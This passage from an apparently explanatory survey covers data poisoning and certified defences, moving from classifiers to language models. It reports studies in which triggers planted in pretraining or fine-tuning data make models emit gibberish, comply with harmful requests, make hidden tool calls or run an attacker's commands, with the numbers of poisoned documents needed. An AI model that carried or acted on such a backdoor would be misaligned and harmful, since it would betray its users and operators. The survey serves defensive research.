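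The largest experiments with AGT retrained only the final layers of an existing network. One taught a classifier for retinal scans to recognise an additional disease, using batches of 6,000 images, half of them showing that disease. Flipping about 600 labels per batch reduced the guaranteed accuracy to that of the network before retraining. Changing every pixel by up to 0.02 in about 500 images had the same effect. With unlimited changes to both features and labels, the guarantee was weaker still. These figures describe what AGT can prove, and a real attack with the same budget might do far less damage.

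AGT typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. In a comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, it certified more than Rosenfeld and colleagues' method only when there were few flips, and it never did better than DPA with 3,000 models. The guarantee applies only to a single choice of starting parameters and data order, and it no longer holds if chance puts more than $n$ poisoned examples in one batch.

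### Solving the whole training run at once

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* removes the looseness by treating the whole training run as one optimisation problem. A binary variable for each example indicates whether the attacker altered it, and other variables represent its new features and label. The equations for every training step link these variables to the final parameters, and a last set of variables counts the test errors. The same variable for the slope appears in every equation that involves it, so no information is lost between steps.

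Any solution the solver finds is an actual attack, which shows that at least this much damage is possible. The solver also relaxes the problem to get an upper limit on the damage, which it keeps tightening. When the upper limit equals the damage done by the worst attack found, that attack is provably the worst possible and the certificate is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper limit is still valid.

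So far this works only for very small problems. All the models in the paper are linear, and each instance had an hour on eight processor threads:

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 4 | replaces 8 examples with arbitrary points |
| Diabetes (regression) | 320 | 10 | shifts 50 responses by up to 0.5 |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 9 | flips labels |

On Halfmoons, the solver proved its attack optimal only for five or fewer flipped labels. With label flips, a fast search can sometimes try every possibility, since there are only about 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100. A search can't try every possible change to the features. Replacing examples with arbitrary points was the hardest case for the solver, because it had to allow for extreme gradients from every example. The paper reduces this problem by keeping the original examples separate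 from a small number of invented ones and deciding only which to swap, which keeps the limits tight for the examples that the attacker leaves alone.

AGT and similar methods certified 0% accuracy in all these settings. The paper attributes this to the small datasets, where each poisoned example makes up a large share of every batch. Like AGT, the exact method assumes fixed starting parameters and a fixed data order, so a new random seed requires a new calculation.

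### Certificates for triggers

A backdoor attacker also changes the test input, by adding the trigger. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), DPA and similar voting schemes cover such attacks assuming the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained on clean data. DPA guarantees that poisoning doesn't change the answer to the image with the trigger, so if the trigger alone fools a clean model, the guaranteed answer is wrong. Sosnin and colleagues' method can include the trigger, but on the retinal scans, pixel changes of 0.009 at test time reduced the certified accuracy below 50% even without poison.

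Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set separate limits on the number of altered training examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The defender trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the training set with random noise added to the features and possibly the labels. Each model then makes a prediction on a noisy copy of the test input, and the defender takes a vote of these predictions.

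To certify the result, the defender needs to know how far the attacker can shift the distribution of these noisy samples. F-divergences are a family of measures of the distance between two probability distributions. The simplest, total variation, directly limits the share of the vote that any attack can change.

Suppose the attacker alters 300 of 60,000 images, the defender draws 100 at a time, and the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.5. About 61% of the samples contain no altered image. Without noise, the defender has to assume that the other 39% could vote for anything, so a prediction is safe only if the winner has more than 89% of the vote. Now let the attacker move each altered image by a distance of at most 1. The noise partly hides such a change, so that a sample with $s$ altered images can shift its vote by at most

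$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s}}{2\times 0.5}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This is 68% for one altered image and 84% for two. Averaged over all samples, the attacker can move 28% of the vote, and the winner needs only 78.5%. Rose and Oprea use other f-divergences that give tighter results than this. Their method can combine different kinds of noise without a new proof for each, and it reproduces the certificates of two earlier methods exactly.

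Sampling the training set strengthens the guarantee against backdoors. An earlier defence, RAB, adds noise to the whole training set and trains on all of it, so the effects of every poisoned example accumulate. On MNIST-1-7, with changes of at most 1 to both training and test images, RAB could not certify anything useful once 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. Rose and Oprea's method still certified more than 45% of test images when 2% was poisoned.

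Adding noise to the labels was much less useful. It improved on plain sampling only in two-class problems, where some predictions on MNIST-1-7 remained certified with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned. With more classes, label noise harmed the learner more than it helped, because a model has only one label per image to learn from, whereas an image with noisy pixels is still mostly readable.

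These guarantees required training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The defender estimates the vote from a limited number of models, so the certificates have a chance of being wrong, which Rose and Oprea set at 0.1%. The certificates cover altered examples, while DPA also covers added and deleted ones.

Adding noise to the features helps only if the attacker can't change them much. On MNIST, the certificates were considerably larger when the attacker could move each altered image by a distance of 1 than when they could change it freely. This advantage almost disappeared at a distance of 2, which an attacker can cover by turning four black pixels white.

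## What becomes of features and labels when a language model is poisoned?

A classifier's training examples have separate features and labels. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, the two overlap. Developers collect text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model learns to predict each token $w_t$ from the tokens before it, by minimising

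$$-\sum_{t=2}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

If every word is one token, the sentence "The invoice is attached" gives three training examples. The input "The" has the label "invoice", "The invoice" has the label "is", and "The invoice is" has the label "attached". Changing "invoice" to "parcel" changes the label of the first example and the features of the other two. Only the last token of a document is a label but never a feature. Whoever writes a document therefore controls both features and labels, and pure label flipping has almost no counterpart in language model training.

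### About 250 documents at every size

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, commonly about 20 tokens per parameter, so a fixed share means far more poison for a larger model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need that much. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

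They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens.

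The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output. Perplexity is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict, as they are in gibberish. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 were not enough for the attack to succeed on any model.

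The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares 250 with the number of documents of the same average length that would make up the 0.1% earlier work assumed.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
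| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

When a model of fixed size was trained on half or double the usual amount of clean text, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. This is evidence against the idea that the count stayed constant across model sizes only because two effects happened to cancel out. Larger models were trained on more clean text, which could have diluted the poison, but they also learn from fewer examples.

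Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model with a smaller, selected dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, they fitted a formula for the success rate with $m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

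$$0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\,m}}$$

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the required share falls from 3% to 0.034%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one may not hold for much larger datasets.

Needing few poisoned documents doesn't make the attack easy to carry out. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get their text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make that page longer.

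### Why clean data doesn't dilute a trigger

A logistic regression with one feature for the trigger may help explain why the poisoned share of the data matters so little. The feature is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. An example's gradient is proportional to its features, so an example without the trigger doesn't change the trigger's weight. Suppose the other features give the attacker's chosen answer a score of −4, or a probability of about 2%, and the clean data keep those features' weights fixed. If training uses each example once with a step size of 0.1, about 50 poisoned examples raise that probability to one half, whether there are a thousand clean examples or a billion.

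The invented spam filter worked the same way. It gave a score of 0 to the brand name that appeared only in the attacker's message, and would have done so however many other messages were in the inbox.

The size of the training steps matters in this model, as it did in the experiments. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. But a real network has no separate weight for the trigger, so clean training can weaken a backdoor. Further pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly, but when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, later clean examples removed the backdoor almost completely.

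This is consistent with the limits for malicious and nasty noise, which concern errors on inputs from the clean distribution $D$. In the example with two inputs, tying the vote on the disputed input $x_1$ took less poison the rarer $x_1$ was. A trigger that never occurs in clean data is the extreme case. No clean examples contradict the poisoned ones, so the attacker only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the association. The model can learn it without any change in its test error on $D$.

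For an indiscriminate attack, the share still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned language models and measured how much worse the poisoned ones predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately

$$C\,\eta^{a}$$

where η is the poisoned share of the tokens. The exponent $a$ varied with the size of the model and the length of training.

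If the losses are smooth and training reaches an optimum, the exponent should generally be 2. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to η, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues instead observed non-integer exponents. They suggest that rare but influential examples cause this, and prove that they can in a simplified linear model. Whatever the exponent, more clean text reduces this kind of damage by lowering η.

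An analysis that states the attacker's budget as a share of the training data can therefore be right about overall accuracy while understating the risk of backdoors. It can also hide a possible defence. If a developer trains on a random tenth of the available documents, the poisoned share stays the same on average, but 250 poisoned documents become about 25, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. However, this defence discards nine tenths of the text, and an attacker who expects it can submit ten times as many poisoned documents.

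### Harder behaviours need more poison

The number 250 applies to one simple backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in 161 runs to make a hidden tool call when a trigger appeared. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but this attack needed more of them. Fewer than 750 never worked, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of clean examples varied only by a factor of four, so this is weaker evidence that the required number is constant than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results.

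*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean examples can dilute a small amount of poison. With 500 poisoned examples, the poison's effect weakened once training batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example each. With 1,500, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% as the number of clean examples grew to 400,000.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more serious behaviour, in which an agent runs a command chosen by the attacker when the trigger appears. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, their most effective attack succeeded on 13% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. A prompt counted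 as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. In a single attempt, the largest model ran the command about half the time.

| Study | Stage poisoned | Behaviour | Too little poison | Enough poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | pretraining | gibberish | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Souly and colleagues | fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | switch to German | | 50 to 90 examples |
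| *Homeopathic Learning* | fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, 100,000 clean examples | German answers to one person | 400 examples | 500 examples |
| *SilentCall* | fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | hidden tool call | under 750 examples | about 1,000 examples |
| Hu and colleagues | pretraining, followed by clean training | attacker's command | 250 documents | about 500,000 documents |

In Hu and colleagues' tests, 250 documents had no effect at any model size. Each document was only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues used. But even with 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more text than Souly and colleagues used, the attack succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts. Most of these smaller tests were single runs, and Hu and colleagues attribute some irregular results to chance.

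The two studies also measured success at different points. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish during and at the end of pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured success after the clean training. The larger amount of poison could therefore mean that the behaviour was harder to teach, or that the later training erased weaker backdoors. Souly and colleagues saw later training weaken backdoors when they trained backdoored models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for a model from the open Pythia family it fell almost to zero.

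Larger models retained more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but they retained less of the poison's effect in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). The poison was text favouring one entity over another, planted in public discussions. An attacker who comments on someone else's article can't change the text before the comment, so they control fewer of the features than someone who writes a whole document. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 74% of the time, compared with 55% without poison. Instruction tuning reduced the difference from 18.6 points to 7.4, leaving about 40% of the original effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters retained less than 15% of the effect. This attack used no trigger, which may explain why later training affected it differently from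 Hu and colleagues' backdoor.

### Prompts as features, answers as labels

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on pairs of prompts and answers so that it learns to follow instructions. They typically compute the loss only on the answer, so the prompt serves as the features and the answer as the label. Someone who contributes whole pairs controls both, while a contractor who edits answers to existing prompts controls only the label.

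An answer used as a label holds much more information than a class name. It may contain hundreds of tokens, and each one is also an input for predicting the next. An attacker who edits answers can therefore teach a model to write something it would never have written before, whereas one who flips labels can only choose from a short list of classes. But an attacker who edits only answers can't add a trigger to the prompts and has to rely on words already there.

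Suppose a dataset has 100,000 prompt-answer pairs, and 100 of the prompts mention a certain product. An attacker who contributes 1,000 pairs can put an unusual trigger in all 1,000 prompts, and no honest answers will contradict the poisoned ones. An attacker who edits the answers to 1,000 randomly assigned prompts will get about one prompt that mentions the product, while the other 99 keep their honest answers. If the dataset were ten times as large and the attacker still edited 1% of the answers, the ratio of poisoned to honest answers for that product would still be about 1 to 99.

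The budget that matters therefore depends on what the attacker controls. It is mainly the number of poisoned pairs for an attacker who writes prompts, and the share of answers poisoned for one who edits randomly assigned answers, as it was for the label-only adversary under Massart noise. An attacker who can choose which answers to edit can rewrite all 100 about the product, leaving no clean answers to contradict the poisoned ones. But 100 may be too few to teach the behaviour, and unlike the prompt writer, this attacker can't create more.

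The choice of examples also affects how well an attack works when the attacker controls both parts. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) compared backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B in three settings. Within each comparison, only the choice of examples to poison differed, while the trigger, target behaviour, clean data and number of poisoned examples stayed the same. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The threshold counts in the table above could therefore be lower for an attacker who selects examples well.

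Souly and colleagues also cite a 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues, in which 100 poisoned instruction examples were enough to give arbitrary phrases a negative association in the language model T5. In *Pick Your Poison* and in Souly and colleagues' own fine-tuning tests, the attacker added a trigger to the prompt and changed the answer. Neither study repeats its attack with only the answers changed, so their results don't show how much changing the prompt contributed.

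### Swapping the preferred answer

Developers also train models on comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two answers, $a$ and $b$, and marks the better one. A reward model $r$ learns to score answers so that they match these choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the probability that the annotator prefers $a$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big)$$

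The label is the choice between the two answers, and everything else is features. An annotator who can only swap the preferred answer is therefore a label flipper. If the reward is a linear function of some features φ, so that $r(x,a)=\theta^\top\varphi(x,a)$, the formula becomes logistic regression on the difference

$$\varphi(x,a)-\varphi(x,b)$$

A swap then changes the gradient by exactly this difference, which the annotator can't choose. If both answers are harmless and similar, the swap has almost no effect. If only 20 of an annotator's 1,000 comparisons include a harmful answer, the annotator can use only those 20 to teach the reward model to prefer harmful answers.

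An annotator who also writes the prompts can request something harmful in all 1,000 cases and add a trigger to each. The trigger can't work on its own in the linear model, because both answers follow the same prompt and any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out. The reward model needs a feature that combines the trigger with the content of the answer. A neural network can learn such combinations, so its reward for a harmful answer can depend on whether the trigger is present.

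Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on reward models by Rando and Tramèr and a 2024 benchmark by Fu and colleagues as evidence that poisoning preference data is feasible. The benchmark includes direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. But according to Souly and colleagues, neither work tests how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The two works therefore can't show whether preference poisoning requires a constant number of poisoned comparisons.

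### Which guarantees carry over?

Kearns and Li's limit holds for any learner, including a language model that answers yes-or-no questions. The algorithms that come close to such limits are harder to apply to language models, since most of them are for halfspaces or assume a particular distribution of inputs. Steinhardt and colleagues' limit on the damage from poisoning requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover training a whole language model.

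Deep Partition Aggregation also works for language models in principle, because Levine and Feizi's proof allows any repeatable training method. A developer would use each document to train only one of many models, then let the models vote on every token of an answer. If every vote is certified against 250 added documents, no attack of that size can change the answer, even when the prompt contains a trigger. The length of the poisoned documents doesn't matter, since each one helps train only one model.

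Each model would have to be much smaller than one trained on all the text. A certificate for 250 additions requires a lead of at least 500 votes, and so at least 500 models. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the undivided text would be enough for one with 13 billion. For fine-tuning, the developer could start all the models from the same pretrained network, as in Levine and Feizi's defence against flipped labels, but the certificate would then cover only the fine-tuning data.

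Rosenfeld and colleagues' certificate for flipped labels requires the features to stay fixed. Poisoned pretraining data and contributed prompt-answer pairs violate this condition. Swapping preferences changes only the labels, so the proof would cover a reward model fitted to the choices by least squares on features from a network the attacker couldn't influence. It wouldn't apply if training also updated the network or if the annotator wrote prompts.

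The results for Sosnin and colleagues' method and the exact mixed-integer programming method come from far smaller training problems, so they don't establish a useful guarantee for a whole language model.
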